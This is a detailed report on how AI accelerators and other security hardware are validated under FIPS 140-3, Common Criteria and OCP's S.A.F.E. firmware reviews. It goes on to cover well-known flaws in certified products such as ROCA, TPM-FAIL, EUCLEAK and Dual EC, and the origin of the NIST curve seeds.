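A vendor can split one chip into several modules and have each validated separately, as Google appears to have done. In February 2026 it listed five modules for testing on the same day: a random number generator, two encryption engines, a storage security module and a computing block. Intel has listed modules with the same or very similar names, and the two companies developed a data-centre networking chip together, so these modules are probably parts of that chip or its successor. If so, one chip needs at least five validations, each with its own boundary and security policy, and a buyer has to read all the policies to find gaps in coverage.

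Modules with the same name have also progressed at different rates. Google's storage security module had reached the final check by 24 July 2026. On 26 November, Intel's two entries under that name were still waiting for corrections, one of them since May. The designs may differ despite the shared name, or one laboratory's report may have needed fewer corrections.

Another Amazon part, the AWS Nitro Card Security Engine, took 377 days to reach the final check in June 2026, according to sec-certs, and 329 of those days were spent waiting. Review, comments and answers took the other 48. The Vera PSC module waited only 22 days, but its first review had already lasted 51 days by 6 November, while the Amazon module's entire first review took 25. Shorter waits have therefore not meant that each stage is faster. Google's Integrated Compute Complex module, which sec-certs first recorded in the queue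 in December 2025, had gone back for corrections by July.

### Links between chips

Thousands of accelerators share the work of training a large model and constantly exchange results. The H100's direct links to other GPUs carry up to 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times the capacity of its connection to the host computer. If the module's boundary encloses only one GPU, all this traffic crosses it.

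FIPS 140-3 is much stricter about keys and passwords than about a user's data. A module may output data unencrypted, as any decryption device does, so a GPU can get a certificate without encrypting its links. A vendor that wants to protect the links needs encryption circuits fast enough not to slow training, and the certificate covers those circuits only if the vendor includes them in the module's boundary.

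On Hopper GPUs, encrypted transfers between the GPU and a customer's protected virtual machine go through a staging area in memory that Nvidia calls a bounce buffer. This adds a step to every transfer, which is tolerable for loading a model once but much less so for continuous traffic between GPUs. Nvidia has since advertised built-in encryption of the links between Blackwell GPUs.

Speed alone does not rule out validation. The list of modules under test includes encryption blocks from Marvell and others, built into chips for very fast optical links. But those blocks follow published network standards, and laboratories already know how to test them. Nvidia's link is proprietary, so a laboratory would need more help from Nvidia to test it.

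### Firmware that keeps changing

A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers only the exact versions it lists, and accelerator firmware changes often. Nvidia's release notes give a minimum firmware version for confidential computing on each Hopper product. The H100 and H200 have the same minimum, while the H20 and H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, have different ones. An operator who needs both confidential computing and FIPS validation needs a version that meets Nvidia's minimum and is listed on the certificate. Such a version may not always exist.

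As the different numbers show, a certificate that names only the H100 does not cover an H20, even though the four products are closely related.

A narrow boundary reduces this problem. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* describes an update for complete servers built around these GPUs. It fixes a memory leak in the server's management controller and replaces some secure-boot keys, but includes no fixes for the tray that holds the GPUs. The update would not affect a certificate for the GPU alone. If Nvidia had validated the whole server, the memory-leak fix would have produced an uncertified version.

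Vendors can split firmware into a small certified part and a larger part that they can change freely. This is sensible anyway because less code then has access to the keys. However, most flaws found later will be in code that the certificate never covered.

### Heat and whole racks

Devices with the strongest physical protection are usually small and run cool. atsec lists two Level 4 certificates since mid-2022, both for IBM hardware security modules, which are cards that store keys and do cryptography with them. Such a card can sit inside a sealed envelope that detects drilling.

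A cover that protects an AI accelerator from probes could also trap heat. An H100 in its plug-in-card form can use 350 watts and has no fan, so the server has to blow air through its heat sink. The versions for large training systems use up to twice as much power. At Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, air vents must not give a clear view of the components, and at Level 3 they must also stop someone from slipping a probe through unnoticed. A vendor might avoid the conflict by putting the strong protection around the chip package and leaving the heat sink outside, but the memory and the power supply would complicate the design.

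Some of Nvidia's current systems join 72 GPUs in a single rack so that they work almost as one machine, and the module could be defined as each GPU or as the whole rack. Validating each GPU as its own module leaves out the switches and cables between them. Treating the rack as the module puts those links inside the boundary, but the physical-security requirements then apply to a cabinet that technicians open whenever a part fails.

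Cisco and Juniper have put large air-cooled routers with replaceable cards through FIPS testing, which offers some precedent. But a router's configuration is fairly stable, and technicians rarely have to swap a card. In a rack of 72 hot GPUs, repairs are routine, and each one would break the seals, which someone trustworthy would then have to replace. Validating individual GPUs or blocks therefore seems more practical, with the connections checked some other way.

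### Post-quantum algorithms

Software vendors can add the post-quantum algorithms ML-DSA (for signatures) and ML-KEM (for agreeing on keys) in an update, but chip makers often cannot, because the first signature check runs in unchangeable code and the device key is fixed at the factory. The H100's identity key is an older type that a large quantum computer could break.

Chips therefore have to support the new algorithms from the start, and vendors have to choose them years before a laboratory tests the chip. Caliptra's second major version added circuits for ML-DSA and ML-KEM, so chip makers that use it don't have to design their own.

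Specialised devices are further along. Thales TCT released its Luna devices with the final versions of the new algorithms in September 2025, and had a certificate covering ML-DSA, ML-KEM and a third method by the end of July 2026. The company claims it was the first to include the full set that the US National Security Agency recommends. About ten months from release to certificate is quick for this scheme. But Thales TCT sells to the US government, and cryptography is the purpose of these devices. An AI chip maker has many other reasons to delay or change a design, and most of its customers do not need a certificate.

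### Which accelerators are in the scheme

Only one leading AI accelerator is known to have been validated. The table shows the status in NIST's lists of modules in government review (updated 26 November 2026) and modules under test (updated 28 November).

| Accelerator | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Certificate 5446, Level 2 |
| Nvidia H200, Blackwell and Rubin | In neither displayed list |
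| AMD Instinct | In neither displayed list |
| Google TPU | In neither displayed list; Google has other modules in both |
| Amazon Trainium | In neither displayed list; Amazon has other modules in both |
| Microsoft Maia | In neither displayed list; Microsoft has other modules in both |
| Intel Gaudi | In neither displayed list; Intel has other modules in both |
| Huawei Ascend | In neither displayed list |

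AMD's one entry is for Versal, a family of programmable chips. Some versions include circuits for AI work, but they do not compete with data-centre GPUs. Huawei has no displayed entries of any kind, although other Chinese companies do, including Alibaba Cloud and the camera maker Hikvision.

These absences are not conclusive. The two lists had nine hidden entries in total, and vendors do not have to appear on the list of modules under test. Some module names also don't identify the product, such as Google's River and CPA2601 Cryptolib, which are both under review. The lists cover only pending work, so a vendor may already hold a certificate under the name of a component.

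## Common Criteria and firmware security reviews

FIPS 140-3 specifies in advance what a laboratory must check. Common Criteria, the international scheme in ISO/IEC 15408, gives vendors much more freedom to define what their product protects and against whom, and a laboratory then tests those claims. Since 2023, cloud companies have also promoted a third approach, in which outside experts review a device's firmware for flaws but do not pass or fail it.

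### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The vendor first writes a security target, which identifies the exact product or part under evaluation, the threats it must withstand, the security functions that counter them, and the assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory tests the product against the security target, and a national certification body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. As with FIPS 140-3, the vendor usually hires the laboratory.

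A protection profile is a ready-made set of threats and requirements for one class of product, such as smart cards or firewalls. Government agencies and industry groups write most of them. Buyers can compare two products that follow the same profile, but if each vendor wrote its security target from scratch, buyers have to read both targets closely. The US scheme accepts only products that follow an approved profile.

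Many certificates also state an evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7.

| Level | Main evidence | Strength of attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests against a functional specification | Basic |
| EAL2 and EAL3 | Design documents and the vendor's own tests; at EAL3, also controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Detailed design and source code | Enhanced-Basic |
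| EAL5 | Partly formalised design | Moderate |
| EAL6 and EAL7 | More rigorous design evidence, with formal proofs at EAL7 | High |

A Common Criteria evaluation assurance level (EAL) describes how thoroughly the laboratory checked the vendor's security claims. It doesn't measure how broad those claims are, so an EAL4 product with a narrow security target may protect against fewer threats than an EAL2 product with a broad one.

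Evaluators measure an attacker's strength with a points system. They search public sources and the vendor's documents for possible weaknesses, then score each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would take. For example, an attack scores 11 if it takes up to a month (4 points) and requires a proficient attacker (3), some restricted design information (3), easy access (1) and ordinary tools (0). An EAL4 product has to resist every attack that scores below 14, so the product would fail if this attack worked. If the same attack needed an expert (6 points instead of 3), it would score 14, and the laboratory could record the weakness and still pass the product.

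A certified product can therefore have known weaknesses that the evaluators judged too hard to exploit. That judgement can go out of date, because an attack becomes easier once somebody publishes a tool for it. The smart-card industry has its own version of the scoring. The specification for Caliptra, an open-source root of trust maintained by CHIPS Alliance, uses that version's definitions of expertise to grade attackers.

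### Reading Nvidia's DRIVE OS certificate

Nvidia obtained an EAL4+ certificate in February 2026, but it covers vehicle software. *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (Brown, 2026) describes the product as a hypervisor, a program that lets several operating systems share one computer without interfering with each other. The hypervisor runs on Orin, Nvidia's chip for cars.

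The security target (NVIDIA, 2025) shows how much the vendor can leave out of an evaluation. It covers only the hypervisor's software and excludes the Orin chip, the firmware that performs secure boot, and the software in the processor's most privileged area. Nvidia assumes that these parts work correctly, that nobody can tamper with the hardware, and that its own developers have not put in a back door. That leaves only outsiders who attack through software and have Enhanced-Basic attack potential, the second lowest of four grades. The target follows no protection profile, so Nvidia chose these limits itself, though the evaluators had to agree that the document was sound.

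These assumptions make sense for a car maker that trusts Nvidia and wants to keep a hacked entertainment system from affecting the brakes. If Nvidia wrote a similar security target for a data-centre GPU, the certificate would be of some use to a cloud customer worried about other customers on the same machine. It wouldn't help an export-control official, because the likely attacker is the chip's owner, who has physical access to the hardware.

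The testing was real but modest. According to Brown, the laboratory, SGS Brightsight in Delft, repeated Nvidia's entire test plan and added a few tests of its own. It then spent three weeks trying to break the product, with one week each on badly handled inputs, hidden functions and failures to check that data is authentic. All of these tests were on software, and the laboratory found no exploitable vulnerability. It did not rate the strength of the cryptography, which is the main subject of a FIPS 140-3 validation. The report's bibliography also lists audits of three Nvidia sites, two in Santa Clara and one in Reno.

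The plus sign in "EAL4+" stands for basic flaw remediation, meaning that Nvidia has a procedure for tracking and correcting reported flaws. It does not mean that the product is more resistant to attack.

Recognition of the certificate also varies by country. Under the worldwide recognition agreement, members accept each other's evaluations of this kind only up to EAL2 plus flaw remediation. A separate European agreement covers higher levels.

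Nvidia issued 14 versions of the security target between August 2024 and December 2025. One early revision changed the scope, and a later one followed a change of product version. Some of the revisions were ordinary edits in response to evaluators' comments, but the claim under test was still changing during the evaluation. The certificate came about 18 months after the first version of the target, and it applies only to version 6.0.9.3.1.

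### No profile for accelerators yet

No data-centre AI accelerator appears to hold a Common Criteria certificate, and nobody seems to have published a protection profile for one. The closest existing profiles are for secure subsystems inside larger chips and for dedicated security components. A vendor could probably use one of these for an accelerator's root of trust, but the certificate would leave out most of the chip, much as a narrow FIPS boundary does.

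A vendor could write its own security target for a whole GPU and take it to a European laboratory, as Nvidia did with DRIVE OS. In the United States, the vendor would need an approved protection profile. To write one, governments and vendors would have to agree on whether the chip's owner counts as an attacker, and they may not.

### The EU's version

The European Union's version of Common Criteria, EUCC, replaced member states' national schemes in February 2025. Evaluations already under way in those schemes had another year to finish, and the Dutch scheme issued the DRIVE OS certificate about a week before that deadline.

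EUCC keeps Common Criteria's security targets, protection profiles and attack scoring, but sorts certificates into two levels, "substantial" and "high", by the depth of the vulnerability analysis. "High" starts at the analysis required for EAL4, so a product that resists only Enhanced-Basic attackers can qualify. Buyers need to look up the attacker grade to know how capable an attacker a "high" product resists.

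EUCC is stricter about what happens after certification. Certificates normally last no more than five years, and their holders have to watch for new vulnerabilities, assess them and report the relevant ones to the certification body. If a vendor has its patching procedure evaluated along with the product, it can release certain fixes, including urgent ones for critical vulnerabilities, before the laboratory examines them. This would suit accelerators, whose firmware changes often. However, EUCC is voluntary, and an accelerator vendor would still have to write a suitable security target.

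### Firmware reviews under S.A.F.E.

Large cloud companies used to hire their own experts to audit a supplier's firmware. Each audit benefited only the company that commissioned it, and the supplier had to go through much the same audit for the next customer. Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, to create a common process called S.A.F.E., according to *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog.

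The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets out rules for firmware security reviews. A vendor picks a reviewer from an approved list, and the two agree on a scope. The reviewer studies the vendor's threat model (its account of who might attack the device and how), or writes one if none exists, and then reads the source code, including the permanent start-up code. The vendor fixes the problems the reviewer finds, and the reviewer checks the fixes.

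There are three scopes, each building on the one before:

- Scope 1 covers code and architecture: ways around secure boot, built-in passwords, leftover debugging access, mishandled keys and memory errors.
- Scope 2 adds the boundaries between components, including confidential computing and attestation.
- Scope 3 adds resistance to physical attacks, such as deliberately induced faults.

One chip can have a Scope 3 review of its root of trust and only a Scope 2 review of its main cores. Someone who reads that a chip "had a S.A.F.E. review" should find out which parts the reviewer examined and under which scope.

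An OCP committee approves reviewers mainly based on sample reports. It looks for evidence that a firm can find vulnerabilities and can also justify concluding that one probably doesn't exist, which takes more work. New reviewers spend a year on probation. A reviewer must not be controlled by a company it audits, or affiliated with a firm that sells vulnerabilities or exploits. But the vendor still chooses the reviewer, so there is the same commercial incentive to be lenient as in FIPS testing. Reviewers have also helped shape the programme. Tetrel's staff took part from the start, according to its *Open Compute Project* page.

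The reviewer gives the vendor a detailed report, usually confidential, and can produce a signed short report for publication. The short report lists each vulnerability with a severity score and identifies the reviewed firmware by its hash. A buyer can compare this hash with the one in a device's attestation to check whether the device is running the reviewed code. A FIPS certificate identifies firmware by version number, so the buyer has to trust the vendor that the number matches the actual file. Intel planned a live demonstration of the S.A.F.E. method at OCP's October 2023 summit.

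A security review under the Open Compute Project's (OCP) S.A.F.E. program does not pass or fail a device. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), a guide from the security firm NCC Group, explains that a review offers only the assurance that someone carried it out by a common method. OCP's marketing obscures this. Under the *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, a device becomes an "approved product", with a logo, once the reviewer submits the report, even if the report lists vulnerabilities that the vendor has not fixed. OCP can drop a reviewer that endorses firmware with built-in passwords, which sets a limited minimum standard, but buyers still need to read the report.

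The vendor also controls what the public sees. Kondziela and colleagues note that nothing is published unless the vendor asks for it, though a reviewer can refuse to issue a short report if the vendor withheld too much information. Published reports are therefore presumably more favorable than the average review. The rules also let a vendor leave a vulnerability out of the report while it works on a fix, typically for up to 90 days. Bryankel calls the short reports "unredacted", which is not quite right for a report published during that period.

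### S.O.L.I.D. adds minimum requirements

For about its first two years, S.A.F.E. had no list of required device features. OCP supplied one in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D., which *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) sets out in a few pages. Some requirements are precise and others deliberately loose, and vendors are supposed to follow their spirit while designing a product instead of treating them as a checklist afterwards.

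According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes one company's review service, accelerators have to meet the general requirements plus those for memory and for roots of trust. Among other things, an accelerator needs:

- firmware signatures that would withstand a quantum computer
- protection against reinstalling old, vulnerable firmware
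- measurement of all firmware and security settings by a root of trust, which reports them on request
- separation between customers who share the device, and complete erasure of their data between uses
- hardware limits on temperature and power, so that malicious software cannot destroy the chip
- a root of trust that resists induced faults and the leakage of secrets through, for example, power consumption
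- a published S.A.F.E. report

Current accelerators would have difficulty meeting some requirements on this list. S.O.L.I.D. requires post-quantum algorithms wherever a device uses public and private keys, which rules out the H100's identity key. It also requires encrypted system memory. Hummel's example is ordinary server memory, and it isn't obvious whether the stacked memory inside a GPU package counts. If it does, the H100 doesn't meet this requirement either.

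S.O.L.I.D. has no certificate of its own. The vendor is responsible for meeting the requirements, and a S.A.F.E. reviewer can check whether it has. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether the device is still secure and why, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The buyer then decides whether to accept the gap. Hummel leaves FIPS 140-3 validation to an expert's judgement in each case, so a device could satisfy S.O.L.I.D. and still be unusable for US agencies that need validated cryptography.

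### NCC Group's review of Caliptra

The best public example of a firmware security review is NCC Group's review of Caliptra version 0.9. Microsoft hired NCC Group to do the review in August and September 2023, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023).

Two consultants spent 30 person-days reviewing the Caliptra firmware (NCC Group, 2023). They examined the permanent start-up code, the first replaceable firmware and the firmware that runs afterwards. In the second week of October, NCC Group checked the fixes and found one new problem. By 13 October the Caliptra team had correctly fixed everything in the report.

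Caliptra is designed solely for security and backed by large chip and cloud companies, yet a short outside review found vulnerabilities in it. This suggests that even capable teams miss flaws in their own code. The review was well timed because it covered version 0.9, before the first full release, and start-up code can't be patched once a manufacturer has put it into silicon.

The review is weaker evidence about today's Caliptra because the second major version added post-quantum circuits, and the 2023 scope covered three layers of code and no circuitry. In a presentation, CHIPS Alliance (2025) describes Caliptra as "OCP SAFE Audited" and "FIPS 140-3 Ready" without tying either phrase to a version. "FIPS 140-3 Ready" means that the designers prepared for validation, not that Caliptra has been certified.

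### Accelerator vendors with published reports

AMD is the only vendor publicly linked to a S.A.F.E. report on an accelerator. In October 2023, Bryankel named AMD as one of the first companies to prototype publishing a short report, for its Instinct MI300X GPUs, but gave no firmware version. Without a version or a hash, an MI300X owner cannot tell whether the review applies to the chip's current firmware, which AMD has very probably updated since.

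Other vendors may have placed reports in OCP's public repository without announcing them. Most of the announced reports cover equipment other than accelerators. SK hynix published one for its PE9010 storage drive, and the firmware company AMI published two in 2024 for the open-source editions of its server start-up and remote-management firmware. An accelerator depends on such firmware in its host server, so these reviews are useful to accelerator owners, but they provide no evidence about the accelerator itself.

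### Checklists and open-ended review

| | FIPS 140-3 | Common Criteria | S.A.F.E. review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Cryptographic module inside a stated boundary | Whatever the security target covers | Firmware and architecture of a device, within an agreed scope |
| Depth | Fixed tests, with source code | Depends on the level; source code from EAL4, plus a search for vulnerabilities | Experts read the source code; physical attacks only in Scope 3 |
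| Duration | H100: about 29 months from first listing to certificate | DRIVE OS: about 18 months, with three weeks of penetration tests | Caliptra: about two months, with 30 person-days of testing |
| Publicity | Certificate and usually the security policy | Certificate, security target and a summary report | Short report, if the vendor agrees; full report usually confidential |
| Updates | A new version needs its own validation | Certificate covers one version; minor changes can get a lighter check | Every production version needs a review, which can concentrate on the changes |
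| Outcome | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | List of findings |

The durations are single cases, and the three products differ greatly in size, so they give only a rough idea of the relative speed.

The main argument for checklists is that they don't depend on how good the reviewer is or how hard the vendor bargains over scope. A government can write "validated to Level 2" into a contract, and a purchasing officer with no technical training can enforce it. Fixed requirements also guarantee that someone checks dull but important details, such as whether the random numbers are really random. Engineers know the requirements before they design the chip, when changes are still cheap.

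Open-ended review is better than a checklist at finding mistakes that nobody anticipated. Most serious firmware flaws are of this kind, because they come from the way a particular product fits together, so a device can have every feature on a checklist and still contain them. In one review that Kondziela and colleagues describe, the boundary between a device's main system and its new protected area was so unclear that an attacker could have used one to break into the other. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, by Nvidia's own security researchers, reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits in the management controllers of data-centre servers.

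An open-ended review that finds no problems is much harder to interpret than a failed checklist item. It may mean that the code is good, that the reviewers were weak, or that they ran out of time, and an outsider who sees only the short report can hardly tell which.

For accelerators, the open-ended reviews probably add more at present. FIPS 140-3 already provides a checklist for the cryptography, but outsiders scrutinize the rest of the firmware far less, and a flaw there could expose a customer's model. These reviews may be hard to scale. Caliptra is a small block with published code, and its review took 30 person-days. A whole GPU has several security and management processors and much more firmware, most of it secret, and OCP wants a review of every production version. No accelerator vendor has publicly shown that it can sustain this.

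## Security flaws found in certified products

Researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in certified security hardware, including in the four well-documented cases below. None involved an AI accelerator, but the hardware did much the same job as an accelerator's root of trust.

| Case | Certificates held | Time unnoticed | Scale | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | FIPS 140-2; Common Criteria EAL5+ for smart-card chips | At least five years | About 760,000 weak keys confirmed, probably many more | University researchers and a security firm |
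| TPM-FAIL (2019) | FIPS 140-2; Common Criteria EAL4+ for one of the two products | Not established | Security parts in several major brands of PC | University researchers |
| YubiKey FIPS Series (2019) | FIPS 140-2 | Not disclosed | Two firmware versions, with thousands of US federal users | The manufacturer |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | Common Criteria, with the two most demanding grades of vulnerability analysis | 14 years | About 80 evaluations | A security firm |

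### ROCA

Infineon, a German chip maker, supplies security chips for identity cards, login tokens and computers. Its chips used a shared software library to generate keys for RSA, a type of public-key cryptography. An RSA private key depends on two large secret prime numbers, and the library generated primes that were much easier to work out than they should have been.

Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) showed in *ROCA* that anyone with a public key from an affected chip could compute the matching private key without touching the chip. The rented computing cost at most about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key, a common length, and $76 for a 1,024-bit key. An attacker could then impersonate the key's owner, read encrypted messages or forge signatures on software.

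The researchers found the flaw by looking for statistical patterns in a large collection of keys from smart cards, without taking a chip apart or seeing Infineon's code. Evaluators at EAL5 do see the source code, but they had missed the flaw.

Infineon's chips were inside many other companies' products, and owners often could not tell from the brand whether their device contained one. The only reliable check was to generate a key on the device and test it. Nemec and colleagues thought the true number of weak keys might be up to a thousand times the number they had confirmed.

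Infineon learned of the flaw on 1 February 2017, and the researchers waited until October to publish so that companies such as Microsoft, Google and HP could prepare updates. Estonia's national identity cards, which citizens use to vote and sign documents online, contained the vulnerable chips. The authorities blocked those cards on 3 November and began replacing their certificates, according to *ROCA* (2017), an article on the Estonian case. The researchers' timeline includes work with manufacturers but no action by a certification body.

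### TPM-FAIL

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip or protected firmware that stores a computer's keys and acts as its root of trust. *TPM-FAIL* reports that TPMs from Intel and STMicroelectronics leaked their private signing keys through small differences in signing time. The researchers recovered a key from Intel's TPM in under two minutes. They also showed that an attacker on the same network could impersonate a company's remote-access server.

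TPM-FAIL is more embarrassing for the evaluators than ROCA because timing leaks were well known by 2019, and the protection profile for the STMicroelectronics chip named them. *TPM—Fail TPM meets Timing and Lattice Attacks* (2019) quotes the researchers' conclusion that Common Criteria testing "may miss attacks that have explicitly been checked for". Both manufacturers developed fixes.

### The YubiKey FIPS Series

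Yubico sells a separate line of YubiKeys for customers who need FIPS validation. In March 2019 its staff found that this line produced partly predictable random numbers just after power-up. The self-tests that FIPS 140 requires caused the flaw by leaving predictable data in a buffer meant for random values, according to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019). Someone who collected several signatures made with these numbers could reconstruct the private key.

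Yubico's other products did not have the flaw, so only customers who had insisted on certification were exposed to it. According to *Yubico Security Keys with a Crypto Flaw* (Schneier, 2019), these customers included thousands of federal employees. Self-tests can still be a good idea, but they add code, and any added code can have bugs.

The CMVP revoked the certification of the two affected firmware versions, and Yubico replaced customers' keys. Yubico had a corrected version available by 30 April, but it was still going through FIPS certification when Yubico published its advisory on 13 June.

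### EUCLEAK

In 2024 the security firm NinjaLab found another flaw in an Infineon library, this time in code for elliptic-curve signatures, a newer alternative to RSA. An attacker with the device and specialised equipment could extract its private key and make a working copy of the device. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the flaw as moderate for its products, because the attacker needs physical possession and has to know which accounts to target. That rating seems fair for an ordinary user, but too low when the suspected attacker is the chip's owner, who already has physical possession.

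The certificates should have covered this flaw. The roughly 80 evaluations required resistance to attackers with high attack potential, except those for TPMs, which required resistance to moderate potential. A commenter on Schneier's (2024) blog post *yubikey side channel attack* quoted these figures and thought the flaw undermined trust in the evaluation process as well as in Infineon. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at NCC Group reproduced the result in late 2024.

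The 80 evaluations probably provided far fewer than 80 independent chances to find the flaw. When a vendor updates a certified chip or builds a new product on it, evaluators normally reuse results from the earlier evaluation. This saves money, but a mistake in the first evaluation can carry over into dozens of later ones.

Infineon had already written a corrected library when NinjaLab published, but the library had yet to pass a new Common Criteria evaluation.

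### Counting flaws in certified products

Four cases can't show how common such flaws are. The best attempt to measure this comes from the sec-certs project at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, where some of the researchers who found ROCA work. The project's archive of NIST's lists supplied many of the dates for the H100's validation.

The project's paper, *sec-certs* (2023), covers all Common Criteria certificates and the documents published with them. The project's software downloads the documents, extracts details such as the product's name, version and assurance level, and matches each product to entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of known flaws. The software also records which certificates refer to which others, information that would have been very useful after ROCA. If someone finds a flaw in a chip, the owners of products built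 on that chip can use these references to learn that their products may have it too.

In one study, products certified against some security requirements had fewer and less severe known vulnerabilities on average. Product type could easily explain part of this correlation. Smart cards tend to have higher assurance levels and far less code than firewalls, so they would probably have fewer reported flaws even if evaluation did nothing.

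For similar reasons, a raw count of flaws in certified products cannot show whether certification helps or harms:

- Researchers don't study all products equally. Suppose they spend four times as long on certified chips as on comparable uncertified ones, and find twice as many flaws. They are then finding flaws in certified chips at half the rate.
- Flaws that a laboratory catches before certification never enter the public catalogue, so the count omits the main benefit.
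- Vendors of certified products may report flaws more openly. Honest reporting then makes certified products look worse.
- A catalogued flaw may be in a feature outside the certified boundary, or in a version that the laboratory never tested.

A fairer test would give the same reviewers equal time on similar certified and uncertified products, without telling them which were certified. Nobody appears to have done this for security chips, and it would be expensive.

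### The defence of certification

Defenders of certification can argue that famous failures are a poor sample, because certification mostly removes common errors that never become public. A survey from the CMVP's early years offers good evidence for this. Laboratories had found security flaws in 80 of 164 modules during testing, and many of those flaws would presumably have reached buyers otherwise. The figure is old, however, and vendors may prepare better now.

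This defence works reasonably well for ROCA and EUCLEAK, since both flaws were subtle. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a comment from the security company RSA, stresses that experts had only just discovered the mathematical flaw in Infineon's method and that the smart-card chip had gone through extensive certification. TPM-FAIL is harder to excuse because the evaluators knew what kind of leak to look for. The YubiKey flaw was not especially subtle either, though it appeared only briefly after each power-up.

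Certification only weakly pushed vendors to disclose these flaws, although that is also one of its purposes. Outside researchers found three of the four and published them after warning the vendors, as is usual in academic research. Yubico found its own flaw and says its policy is to publish such advisories. But a quiet fix would have been difficult, because the corrected firmware needed a new validation and customers who need certified products check version numbers. The EU's newer scheme requires certificate holders to monitor and report vulnerabilities, but it began operating after all four flaws came to light.

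There is better evidence that certification speeds up recalls. US agencies have to stop using a revoked module, which puts pressure on both the vendor and the customer. Yubico estimated that within three months of the discovery, most affected keys had been replaced or were being replaced. Without such a requirement, owners of cheap tokens might have kept them for years. But the fixes also had to be certified, which delayed official approval of both the YubiKey firmware and Infineon's corrected library.

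On balance, the cases suggest that certification catches ordinary mistakes and, at least under FIPS, can remove products with known flaws from government use. They offer little evidence that a certified product will withstand a determined attacker with a laboratory.

### Dual EC

A product can also follow its standard fully and still be insecure because the standard is bad. A clear example is Dual EC, one of four random-number generators in a standard that NIST published in 2006. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, had promoted the design, which was much slower than the alternatives.

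Dual EC relied on two fixed constants that came from the NSA. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number related to them. Anyone with that number could use a small amount of the generator's output to predict the rest, including future encryption keys. Shumow and Ferguson could not tell whether anyone had the number.

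In September 2013, newspapers reported leaked NSA documents that pointed strongly to a deliberate backdoor in Dual EC. NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC that month and later removed it from the standard. Mathematicians now commonly treat the matter as settled. For example, Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, writes without qualification that the NSA inserted a backdoor.

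FIPS validation made the problem with Dual EC worse. The standard let developers generate their own constants, which would have prevented the NSA from exploiting it, but OpenSSL's developers learned that a validated module had to use the NSA's constants. In 2013 they also discovered that a bug kept Dual EC from working at all in their validated module, even though the module had passed the official tests.

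An attacker can also take over a backdoor of this type. Juniper, a network equipment maker, used Dual EC with a constant of its own. In 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers then established that someone had replaced the constant. Whoever replaced it could probably read customers' encrypted traffic.

### The origin of the NIST curve seeds

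After Dual EC, people became more suspicious of other numbers the NSA had supplied, most importantly the "seeds" of the NIST elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a mathematical structure on which a system of keys and signatures can run, and everyone who uses a standard curve shares the same one. NIST published its curves in 2000. A fixed procedure hashed each curve's seed to produce part of the curve's formula.

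The hash prevented the NSA from designing a curve directly, but the agency could still have tried huge numbers of seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. In 2019, a researcher, Steve Weis, asked NIST for records of where the seeds came from, and NIST replied that it had none, according to MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. The usual story was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke about deserving a raise and then forgotten the exact words.

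The story was wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reimplemented the procedure in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) and reproduced the published seeds, with start times between May 1997 and April 1998.

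This makes a backdoor in the seeds much less plausible because it limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to aim for a rare class of weak curves, but it needed 2<sup>70</sup> possible seeds. By Valsorda's estimate, an agency that could pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, would have had barely 2<sup>30</sup> choices, about a trillion times too few.

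The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as were published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. Valsorda suspects a bug or a quirk of the checking software. The estimate already allows generously for the skipped seeds, so they are not good evidence of a backdoor.

### New weaknesses in December 2026

An honestly chosen curve can still be weak if the mathematical problem behind all such curves is easier to solve than people believed. This possibility became much more pressing on 2 December 2026, when the NSA told operators of US national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which refers to recent discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

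Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and are not an immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies have not named the algorithms and will not publish their methods.

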